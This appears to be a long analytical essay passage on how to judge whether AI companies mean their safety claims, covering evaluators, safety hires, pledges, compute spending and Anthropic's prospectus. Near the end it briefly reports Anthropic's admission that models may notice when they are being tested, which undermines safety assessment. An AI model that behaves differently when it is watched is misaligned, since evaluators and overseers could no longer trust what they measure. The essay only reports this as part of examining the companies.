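Companies could have innocent reasons for choosing evaluators themselves. The field has only a few dozen organisations, most qualified people have worked with the companies, and no public body was ready to make the appointments in September. METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that it benefits from free access to their products and that some of its staff have close personal ties to people who work at them.

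Those reasons will weaken as governments build their own expertise. In September Newsom signed two laws, one setting standards for evaluators and the other creating a public register of them. He also asked a group of experts whether California should require embedded evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If Anthropic or OpenAI instead backed a law that had a public agency appoint the evaluators and barred the company from dismissing them or editing their reports, it would be giving up the chance to cheat. An uncommitted company would be more likely to praise evaluators in public while lobbying to keep choosing its own.

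## What hiring shows about a company's intentions

Besides giving outsiders access, a company can hire its own people to look for dangers and object when they find them. Such an appointment has several stages, and a company with no interest in safety could complete the early ones while giving up almost nothing.

### The stages of an appointment

| Stage | What outsiders usually see | What it costs a company that does not care about safety |
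|---|---|---|
| **Advertisement** | The duties and the salary | Almost nothing, since it can leave the post empty |
| **Announcement** | A name and some praise | A salary, in return for good publicity |
| **Reporting line** | Sometimes a manager's name | Little, because a manager can listen to advice and ignore it |
| **Budget** | Very little | Money and staff, though some of the work will also improve the product |
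| **Authority over releases** | A policy document, and occasionally a late product | Nothing while the authority goes unused, and perhaps a great deal afterwards |
| **Length of stay** | A departure, often without a reason | The continued presence of someone who gets in the way |

An appointment becomes a hard-to-fake sign of a company's intentions when the appointee stops or delays something valuable, and a stronger one if she keeps her post and powers afterwards. A veto that has never been used is ambiguous, because every product may have been safe enough, or the holder may have expected to be punished for objecting.

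Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, offer a way to tell whether an ethics office has power or is merely symbolic. According to a theory they borrow from organisation studies, a unit has power if it handles uncertainties that affect other units, the organisation could not easily replace it, and the main work would soon suffer without it. An investigator would ask whether projects need the office's approval, whether the office has ever refused it, and whether other units then obeyed. She would also ask about the office's budget, its size relative to the development teams, and who can dismiss its members.

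The advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 does badly on these questions. Its members were unpaid volunteers from outside the company, who were to meet four times a year and give advice that developers could ignore. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of criticism of its membership, and this does not seem to have delayed any of the company's work.

Even an ethics office with power can mislead outsiders. Biddle and colleagues describe one that is too small for its company, one that managers bypass when a deadline is close, and one that enforces some rules while helping to hide misconduct. A company could also let its ethics staff block a minor product to make the staff look powerful, so an outsider needs to know how much the blocked product was worth.

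Biddle and colleagues also argue that when a company advertises its ethics office but won't answer questions about it, outsiders have some reason to suspect ethics-washing, or displaying ethical concern without letting it affect decisions. They accept that a silent company may still take ethics seriously. Silence is probably weaker evidence than they suggest, because company lawyers discourage frank answers on almost any subject.

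### Four reasons to hire

A company may hire a philosopher or a safety lead to get the work done, to reassure outsiders, to attract other good people, or to keep that person from criticising it from outside. Most hires probably serve more than one of these purposes, but each purpose leaves different evidence.

A company that needs the work done will hire even when it can't tell anyone, and something will go wrong if the post stays empty. A company that mainly wants to reassure people will tend to hire after a scandal and choose someone who speaks well in public. Hires meant to attract other recruits also need publicity, but it has to reach students and researchers. Jack Clark of Anthropic was speaking to such an audience in June 2026 when he advised young people to study philosophy and said of philosophers, "We've just hired a whole bunch of them here" (University of York, *Tech boss recommends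 studying philosophy in the Age of AI*, 2026).

A company can absorb a critic without planning to. Akyol (2026), in *Thinkers Into Hinkers?*, argues that institutional pressure turns critical thinkers into "hinkers", who apply an established framework and stop asking whether it is legitimate. An outsider could look for critics who fall silent after joining, but silence can have other causes. Critics may sincerely think better of a company's safeguards after seeing them, or the company's review of what staff publish may keep them quiet. None of the five people discussed below had become known mainly for attacking the company that hired them, which counts a little against absorption in their cases.

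A respected person's decision to accept a post is also weaker evidence of a company's intentions than it may seem. In a 2024 forum thread, *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked at OpenAI / Anthropic / Deepmind worked on safety?*, one commenter gives reasons to accept even a ceremonial role. The appointee could monitor the company, and the people building its models might take the dangers more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who was worried. So a sincere and well-informed researcher may take a job that she knows gives her no power.

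### The philosophers and the model welfare researcher

Philosophers have been moving into AI companies in noticeable numbers, though nobody seems to know how many. KALW's *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (2026) reproduces an interview in which Benjamin Sutherland, who wrote about the trend for *The Economist*, said he couldn't get good figures. He thinks the philosophers hold fairly senior positions. The best-known cases are at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

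| Person | What the company hired them to do | Work that outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| **Amanda Askell**, Anthropic | Shape the behaviour of Claude, from 2021 | A 78-page constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which she led |
| **Joe Carlsmith**, Anthropic | Work on Claude's character, from 2025 | Parts of the same constitution |
| **Kyle Fish**, Anthropic | Study whether models have experiences or interests that matter morally, from 2024 | A welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025; three months later, a feature that lets some models end abusive conversations |
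| **Iason Gabriel**, Google DeepMind | Lead work on AI and morality | Research papers, including a long one in 2024 on the ethics of AI assistants |
| **Henry Shevlin**, Google DeepMind | Work on machine consciousness, relationships between people and AI, and readiness for human-level AI, from May 2026 | Too recent to judge |

A constitution here is a document setting out the values and rules a company wants its model to follow. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, so Askell's work affects the product directly, unlike the advice of Google's council. Anthropic has published the text, so anyone can compare it with what Claude does. The constitution is good evidence that Anthropic needed a philosopher's work.

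Askell's influence is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would put ethics before sales, because the constitution helps with both. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that analyst Mandeep Singh thinks Anthropic's guardrails and constitution have helped it win business customers. A company interested only in revenue could want an honest model that doesn't embarrass its users. Askell's influence would reveal more about Anthropic's priorities if she had held up a release because the model's character was not good enough, but there is no public record that she has.

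In an *Economist* article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, Gabriel argues for the usefulness of his field by attributing an industry-wide fall in made-up answers partly to teaching models the limits of their own knowledge. If he is right, companies have an obvious commercial need for philosophers. But he is describing the value of his own profession, and better training data or access to search engines could have produced much of the improvement.

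Work on model welfare has less obvious commercial value, since few customers care how Claude is treated. That makes Fish's appointment somewhat better evidence that people at Anthropic believe what they say about it. A cynic can answer that a model that might have feelings sounds more impressive than one that certainly doesn't. Observer reports that the industry's leaders disagree about model welfare. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has called it very important, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has warned that treating AI systems as conscious could be dangerous for society.

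The measures Anthropic has taken on its models' behalf have cost it little money. Claude can end a conversation only in rare and extreme cases, so the feature loses the company almost no business. If Anthropic refused a profitable use of Claude because the work might distress the model, that would be much harder to explain as publicity.

Some of these philosophers have kept university posts. Shevlin still works part-time at Cambridge, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. Harvey Lederman, who announced in July that he was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character", will continue to teach at New York University, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations*. People with another job can resign more easily, so if they stay, they are more likely to think the work is worthwhile. But a company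 is less likely to give a part-time employee a final say over its products.

### The charge of ethics-washing

Scholars including Deborah Johnson, who wrote one of the first computer ethics textbooks, have accused AI companies of ethics-washing. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* summarises the suspicion about philosophers in particular. On this view, hiring them suggests to the public that the models are so advanced that serious people must think about them, and it lets a company make a show of commitment to safety. Even philosophers who are free to work as they choose ultimately answer to investors.

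Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) argues that the owners of AI companies hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their projects but refuse any change that would slow development or reduce profits. It calls it naïve and "in fact ridiculous" to suppose that these owners have a genuine interest in ethics.

The claim about the owners' interest is an assumption about motive, and no hire could count as evidence against it. The claim about rubber stamps is easier to check, and it fits Askell's job poorly because she helps write the rules a model learns from and does not just approve the finished product. The most serious accusation is that companies refuse any change that would slow them down or cost them money. A critic can fairly point out that none of the work in the table above is known to have delayed a release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed models over safety,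 but nobody has connected those delays to a philosopher.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thinks the hires are substantive. "They're hiring good people," he told Observer, people who "probe the issues" and don't merely explain the companies to the public. He knows the field well enough to judge their ability, but he once supervised Shevlin's doctoral work and may be inclined to think well of the appointment.

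Hiring able people does not settle whether a company is sincere, because a company that wanted only to seem reassuring would want them too. A philosopher whom colleagues respect is far more reassuring than a publicist with a philosophy degree. But able people are risky to hire for show, which favours Godfrey-Smith's view. They notice when nobody listens to them, they can find other work, and other academics will believe them if they resign and explain why. The added risk is small if they have signed an agreement to keep quiet.

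OpenAI's use of philosophers is harder to assess than Anthropic's. The Week reports Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules, but in the 2025 interview where he made the remark, he said the company had consulted them. Consulting hundreds of people takes some effort, but without names or a record of what they recommended, outsiders can't tell whether their advice changed anything at the company.

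Biddle and colleagues define ethics-washing by behaviour, because outsiders can observe behaviour more easily than intentions. Under their definition, a chief executive who sincerely wants an ethics team but gives it too little power to matter could still be ethics-washing, so proving that a company is ethics-washing doesn't prove that it is acting in bad faith.

### OpenAI's head of preparedness

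OpenAI set up its preparedness team in late 2023 to track whether its models could help cause catastrophes, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. No head of the team has stayed in the job for a year.

| Head | In the post | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| **Aleksander Madry** | Late 2023 to July 2024 | OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning and made no public announcement. |
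| **Joaquin Quiñonero Candela** | July 2024 to March 2025 | He became an intern on a team working on healthcare, and said so on LinkedIn three weeks later. |
| **No head** | March 2025 to February 2026 | Several teams shared the work. |
| **Dylan Scandinaro** | February to July 2026 | He moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. |

Madry's removal is the most worrying of these changes if a former senior employee is right that he was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The employee spoke anonymously to Obsolete, Garrison Lovely's newsletter. OpenAI reassigned Madry a few days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety. He continued to do some safety work, according to *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025). He may have been more useful on reasoning, which was then the company's most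 important line of research.

Candela said he left because he had been a manager since 2009 and wanted to write code again. A spokesperson told Obsolete that by then a staff committee, the Safety Advisory Group under Sandhini Agarwal, was deciding which safeguards each model needed. So an outsider who watched only the head of preparedness might have missed who was making those decisions. Another former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI kept details of its safety procedures so separate that it was hard even for employees to find out what the company had promised, whether it had kept its word and who was responsible.

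In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a leadership position with a salary of up to $555,000 a year plus shares. The salary made headlines, but it is poor evidence of commitment because a company that wanted only the publicity could have afforded it just as easily. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI's revenue was then about $24 billion a year, so it took in the equivalent of that salary roughly every twelve minutes.

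The timing is consistent with both a real need and an effort to reassure. Families were suing OpenAI over suicides and delusions that they blamed on ChatGPT, and a *New York Times* investigation had found nearly fifty users who had mental health crises while talking to it. The company had also just warned that its coming models might pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that one of its coding models had received that rating by the time OpenAI filled the post. The need was therefore real, though Altman may also have had other motives.

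Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reproduces Altman's post announcing the appointment. He called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere" and said the two would make changes "across our entire company". Scandinaro had spent nine months working on safety at Anthropic, after nearly three years as a product manager at Google DeepMind. In his own post, he wrote of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". Hiring from a rival known for caution was likely to impress outsiders, but it was also a sensible way to find someone who knew the work.

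The arrangement lasted less than six months. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) describes this as part of the company's preparation for selling shares. OpenAI denied it. A spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for self-improving AI, all of whom report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

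Much of the disagreement is about the word "disbanded". TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not dispute having given the team's subjects to senior staff in existing teams. TNW also makes a fair case that analysts who sit beside the engineers may have more influence than a central office whose warnings people ignore. The drawback is that no single team now sees all the risks together, and outsiders no longer know whom to hold responsible. OpenAI had already broken up two other safety teams in 2024.

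Short stays are also common at OpenAI. Twelve executives had left in 2026 by mid-August, according to TNW, and the chief revenue officer announced her departure after eight months. Her short stay doesn't show that OpenAI has no interest in revenue. The long gap before Scandinaro's appointment is harder to excuse, because a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to leave its top sales job empty for ten months.

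OpenAI handled releases better than the history of the post would suggest. In early August, days after the reorganisation, it slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company calls critical. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reports that OpenAI cited both security and alignment as reasons. TNW notes that the company has not said who made the decision. Anyone relying on the appointment would probably have been too optimistic about the preparedness team in February and too pessimistic about OpenAI's caution in July.

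### Counting jobs

One appointment may be unusual, so some observers count many jobs at once. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) gathered the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026, and published their analysis through Epoch AI as *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*

| Share of open positions | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
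| **Sales and related work, a year earlier** | 17% | 18% |
| **Sales and related work, March 2026** | 31% | 28% |
| **Of which, helping customers adopt AI** | 11% | 17% |
| **Research, March 2026** | 12% | 7% |

These figures show what the companies wanted more of, which may differ from what they valued. A company with a full research department and a new product will advertise mainly for sales staff. If a company advertises 40 research jobs out of 200 one year and 40 out of 400 the next, research's share of its advertised jobs halves, although it is looking for just as many researchers. DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google sells its models, so the companies aren't directly comparable either.

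Denain and Hutcheson warn that one job advertisement may lead to ten hires, one or none. A company may also leave an old advertisement up or post the same job in several cities. Advertisements don't cover existing staff, people who move between teams, or people the company approaches privately.

The results depend heavily on how jobs are categorized. Another count, *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, used Anthropic's Claude Code to sort open roles at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. It classed about 40% of roles at Anthropic, and about the same share at OpenAI, as sales and related work, roughly ten points above the Epoch figures. It also found chip and hardware jobs only at DeepMind, whereas Denain and Hutcheson found 21 chip jobs at OpenAI. Different dates may explain some of these discrepancies, but the sorting probably explains much of them.

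Safety jobs are especially hard to classify. In the 708-role count, alignment and interpretability came under research, while AI safety shared a category with ordinary computer security. The count showed the most safety openings at Anthropic and none for OpenAI's alignment team. The lack of openings could mean that OpenAI was neglecting alignment, that the team was full, or that it recruited by other means.

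Counting the staff a company already has would avoid some of these problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, concluded from what she called a rough estimate that the industry's safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous summary of her column, puts safety staff at about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It also notes that she did not disclose her method or define safety work.

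A different definition could double or halve the result. If the four companies also employed 300 people on security and preventing misuse whom Olson left out, including them would raise the share to 6.1%. If only half of her 373 people worked on catastrophic risks, the share for that work would be 1.7%. The result is also an average across companies that differ widely. Mentat cites reports of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

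It is also unclear what share of safety roles a committed company would have. A laboratory that cared only about safety would still need accountants, and one that sold its models would need sales staff. How the share changes within a single company is more informative than its level. After Olson's column, Anthropic transferred staff to safety and related work. Those transfers equal more than a quarter of her total for all four companies, and a count of advertisements would include none of them.

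### If automation is near, why hire anyone?

Critics often use the same job advertisements to question the companies' sincerity. They argue that if the companies' leaders believed their own predictions that AI will soon replace large numbers of workers, they wouldn't keep hiring engineers and sales staff.

How much a hire reveals about a company's expectations for AI depends on how soon the new employee pays for herself. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding and training an engineer costs $150,000, after which she brings in $25,000 a month more than she costs. The company recovers its money in six months. Even leaders certain that AI would replace her in two years would expect to gain $450,000 by hiring her now. Hiring her is therefore evidence only against a belief that AI will replace her within about six months.

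Growth weakens the argument further. Anthropic's annual revenue grew about fivefold in the five months to May 2026, to $47 billion, according to ETV Bharat. If its workload grew as fast and AI tripled what each employee could do, the company would still need two-thirds more people.

| Whom the company hires | Forecast that the hiring counts against | Forecast that it fits |
|---|---|---|
| **Experienced engineers** | AI will replace them within months. | AI will replace most of them in two to five years. |
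| **Graduates who need years of training** | AI will do most junior work within a year or two. | Junior work will last long enough to repay the training. |
| **People who sell AI or help customers use it** | AI will soon sell and install itself. | AI will replace many of the customers' own staff. |

Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years is compatible with the hiring that Denain and Hutcheson found, because a company that expected its customers to automate their offices would want more people to sell and install the software. Graduate recruitment would be a better test of whether Anthropic believes the warning, especially if the company were spending heavily on training that took four or five years to pay off.

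At Davos in January 2026, Amodei also made a much bolder forecast, that models might be doing most or all of software engineers' work within six to twelve months. His company's hiring of engineers that March is some evidence that he didn't believe the fastest version. But on the invented figures above, an engineer who started in March would have paid for herself by September, and a company may want engineers to direct the models even when the models write all the code.

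The growth in jobs helping customers adopt AI is better evidence of whether the forecasts are true than of whether they are sincere. Denain and Hutcheson take it as a sign that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. If so, automation may spread through the economy more slowly than the models' abilities suggest, even if Amodei sincerely expects it to spread quickly.

Observers sometimes treat a job advertisement as a sign that a company believes its own forecasts. In 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for a scientist to study what would follow artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most mental work. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* suggested that the company was either preparing for such systems or at least signalling that it thought them possible. Google could easily afford one researcher's salary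 for either purpose, so the advertisement doesn't show which it had. If a company stopped hiring junior engineers while its revenue was still growing, that would be far better evidence that it expected AI to do their work.

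## Checking words against pledges, spending and legal filings

A company that advertises a job but never fills it has not broken a promise to outsiders. But if a company pledges to spend a certain amount on safety by a certain date, outsiders can check after that date whether it did.

A pledge with a number and a date is still only talk on the day it is announced, but it can be tested later. A promise to take safety seriously can't be tested, because almost any conduct is compatible with it. A company that doesn't intend to keep its word should prefer a vague promise, so making a precise one is slight evidence of sincerity even before the date arrives.

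A broken pledge is harder to interpret. The company may never have meant it, circumstances may have changed, or nobody could have kept it. A company whose circumstances changed can usually say what changed, and has little reason not to announce a new target. If the pledge was impossible from the start, someone could have worked that out at the time, so the company was careless at best. A company that never meant its pledge has the most to gain from saying nothing and hoping people forget.

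How much a breach reveals also depends on how hard the pledge was to keep. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of companies committed to safety and 20% of uncommitted ones would keep a modest pledge. An observer who thinks a company is 40% likely to be committed should lower that estimate to 20% if the company breaks the pledge. If the pledge was so ambitious that only 30% of committed companies and 5% of uncommitted ones would keep it, she should lower her estimate only to 33%.

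### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team, Superalignment, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Less than a year later, its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, and that it never came close to getting 20%. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* later put the figure at about 1% or 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

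The pledge was less precise than it sounded. According to Quartz, one person told Fortune that OpenAI had never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The table shows how much difference this makes. It assumes, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and used 200 units over the following year. If the team got 1% or 2% of what the company used, it got 2 or 4 units.

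| What the pledge might have meant | Units due in the first year | How much of that 2 to 4 units would cover |
|---|---|---|
| **A fifth of everything the company used** | 40 | 5–10% |
| **A fifth of the July 2023 amount, every year** | 20 | 10–20% |
| **A fifth of the July 2023 amount, spread over four years** | 5 | 40–80% |

If OpenAI's computing power grew faster than this, even 2% might have satisfied the weakest reading of the pledge, but the people who spoke to Fortune said the team never received what the company had promised.

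The same growth makes it hard to argue that the pledge was infeasible. OpenAI had fixed the amount at its July 2023 level, so it became a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. Changed circumstances are a somewhat better excuse. ChatGPT's users needed many chips, and Sutskever's vote to remove Altman in November 2023 probably hurt his team's requests. But ChatGPT was already seven months old when OpenAI made the promise, so the company could have foreseen much of the demand.

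Fortune's article questions how serious OpenAI ever was about the pledge. Insincerity would explain the refusals, but so would an internal failure in which the researchers who wanted the pledge got it announced without first persuading whoever allocated the chips. Either way, an outsider who relied on the pledge would have misjudged how OpenAI's decision-makers would allocate chips when a safety team and other users wanted the same ones. The six sources all knew the same disbanded team and may share a grievance, so their accounts aren't fully independent. OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power the team received.

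### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023. It promised to pause training or hold back a model if the model's abilities exceeded what the company's safety measures could handle. TIME (2025) described the policy as voluntary and non-binding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told the magazine that competitors who saw the company "doing this well" would have more incentive to copy it.

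Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), on 24 February 2026. The policy now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Holden Karnofsky, who works at the company, has publicly explained the change. OpenAI had moved in the same direction in 2025. According to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, OpenAI updated its safety framework so that it could weaken its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

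Anthropic can amend its voluntary policy whenever it likes, and the changelog lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from that year. Strictly speaking, then, the company withdrew its promise rather than broke it, but that is little comfort to anyone who joined or supported the company because of the promise.

Competition was easy to foresee in September 2023, when ChatGPT was nearly a year old. This weakens the defence that circumstances changed because competitors kept advancing and no law required them to stop as well. A promise to stop regardless of what competitors do is useful mainly when they don't stop. Once Anthropic's promise depended on what competitors did, it became more like the conditional offers that an uncommitted company can also make.

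Kaplan's remark suggests a better defence. If Anthropic mainly wanted other companies to adopt the same rule, it had less reason to keep the rule once they declined. People who relied on the promise could still reply that Anthropic should have told them in 2023 that the promise would lapse if no other company followed.

The way Anthropic withdrew the promise counts somewhat in its favour. It published a dated new version, so anyone could compare the two texts, whereas an uncommitted company might have left the old pledge in place and ignored it. The change in February also did not mean that Anthropic would release whatever it built, since its next big decision, six weeks later, was to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

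### Scores on the White House commitments

Two pledges may not be typical, so some researchers have scored many at once. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then searched what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave the company 1 on an indicator if they found enough evidence and 0 if they didn't.

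| | Score |
|---|---|
| **OpenAI (highest)** | 83% |
| **Average of all 16 companies** | 53% |
| **Apple (lowest)** | 13% |
| **Average for protecting model weights** | 17% |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon took the top six places, and all six belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to produce evidence before the cut-off. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model.

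A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. A company that guards its model weights well, for example, has good reason not to describe how. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything.

High scores can also mislead. OpenAI came first, although the evidence covered a period that included the end of its Superalignment team. A yes-or-no indicator for advancing safety research doesn't measure how many chips the researchers got. The scores also don't show what the commitments changed, because a company that already tested its models could sign, carry on as before and score well. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as keeping them, and that companies report what they did.

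The researchers modelled their method on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much companies disclose about their models. A company can score well on it without having kept any particular promise. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic earns a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. This information is useful to publishers, but it doesn't help in judging whether Anthropic would delay a dangerous model.

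Companies also assess whether they have kept their own pledges. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The phrase covers both the promises it has kept and those it has not, so readers need an outside source to tell them which are which.

### Six per cent of research computing

Spending is harder to fake than a policy document, because a company can't use the same chip for safety research and for training its next product at once. On 17 September 2026, five days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic published figures on its own chip use in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work.

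According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), the week ran from 13 to 20 July, and the safety work included alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The share was 12% for research that AI agents carried out. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

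The company did not put a dollar value on this, but its spending gives a rough upper limit. It spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). If all of that had gone to research and the July week was typical, 6% would be about $540 million over six months. The real amount must be lower because much of the computing power served customers.

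One week is a small sample, and the safety share can change even if the amount of safety work stays the same. Suppose safety research uses 6 units of computing power and all other research uses 94. If the company pauses a training run that was using 50 of those 94 units, the safety share rises from 6% to 12% with no additional safety research. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies agree to slow down.

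It is hard to judge whether 6% is a lot. Anthropic cautions that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, so a committed company might spend far more on safety researchers' salaries than on their computing. The Superalignment figures are a poor comparison because they cover one team at another company about three years earlier, and the promised 20% was a share of a fixed amount. Anthropic has suggested that other laboratories regularly publish the same measurements, but it concedes that there is no standard method, so a company could double its reported share by counting security work as safety.

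Anthropic could have reported a larger number by counting half of the dual-purpose work. It didn't, which is mild evidence of honest reporting, although a low starting figure will also make later growth look better. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, and outsiders will be able to check whether it does.

The company also wants outside evaluators to monitor such figures. How much this helps readers will depend on what the evaluators can publish. When METR studied the speed of Anthropic's progress, Anthropic redacted much of the result, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder for others to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

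### What the prospectus shows

In Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages cover risks. According to the Associated Press, its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" is about AI systems built and run without enough safeguards, particularly if people misuse them or let them act with great autonomy.

Amodei's essays contain similar warnings, but a prospectus carries a legal risk that an essay does not. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, or left out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. Buyers don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable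 care. Regulators do not vouch for the contents, and Anthropic had to state on the cover that calling the prospectus officially approved would be a crime.

Investors can sue over a fall in the share price if the lawyers leave out a risk that later materialises, but nobody loses money because the lawyers listed a risk that never did. Careful lawyers therefore list almost everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

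Anthropic's lawyers had a particular reason to mention extinction in the prospectus, because Amodei had publicly given it a probability of at least 10% and leaving it out would have looked like concealment. They would have needed to include it even if he had privately thought the idea absurd. Suppose that 99% of companies whose leaders believed such a warning would repeat it in their prospectus, and that 95% would do so if their leaders had said it publicly without believing it. An observer who initially thought there was a 40% chance that the leaders believed the warning should raise that estimate to only 41% if the prospectus includes it, but lower it to about 12% if the prospectus omits it.

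Before Anthropic's filing came out, a website called The State of AI predicted that the lawyers would describe the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, because securities law treats financial loss as the worst outcome. The prediction was partly right, since many of the filing's warnings end with damage to Anthropic's business, but the word "existential" does appear. Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

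Liability does make other parts of the filing more believable. A false statement about what the company already does, such as how it tests its models, could cost it money, and so could an insincere opinion. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that a company can be liable if its registration statement gives an opinion it does not sincerely hold. A statement about what AI could do someday exposes Anthropic to much less legal risk than one about what Anthropic now does or thinks. The filing's acknowledgement that people within the company share the concern about existential risk is of the second kind, though Hubinger and others had already said so publicly.

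Admissions that might deter share buyers are also stronger evidence of sincerity than general alarm. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic conceded in a draft of its prospectus that models may notice when the company is testing them, which is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Nolan reports that in the published version Anthropic added that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. It also warned that its public positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. Lawyers would list these risks anyway, but the last one counts against the view that the company's safety warnings are free advertising, because Anthropic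 was telling investors that they could be expensive.

The filing is most useful for showing what Anthropic avoids promising. The company calls its aim of benefiting humanity its "Company Purpose", a term that appears 42 times, but it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this aim. The Los Angeles Times compares this to Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", and notes that seven years after Google went public, regulators accused it of deceiving users about privacy. The draft called safety work "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and gave no figure for what Anthropic spends on it. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will pace development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the filing understates what the company would give up for safety. If so, readers who rely on it will expect too little of Anthropic,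 because its lawyers had strong reasons not to promise shareholders a sacrifice.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares in June 2026 under the same law. About 38 of the 277 pages in its filing, or 14%, covered risks, compared with 28% for Anthropic. The shared law can't explain the whole difference, but page counts are a crude measure. Anthropic had an unusual ownership structure to explain and sells little except AI, while SpaceX also has rockets and satellites, whose dangers are more familiar. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so comparing how the two companies describe that danger would be more informative than counting pages.

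### The shelved model

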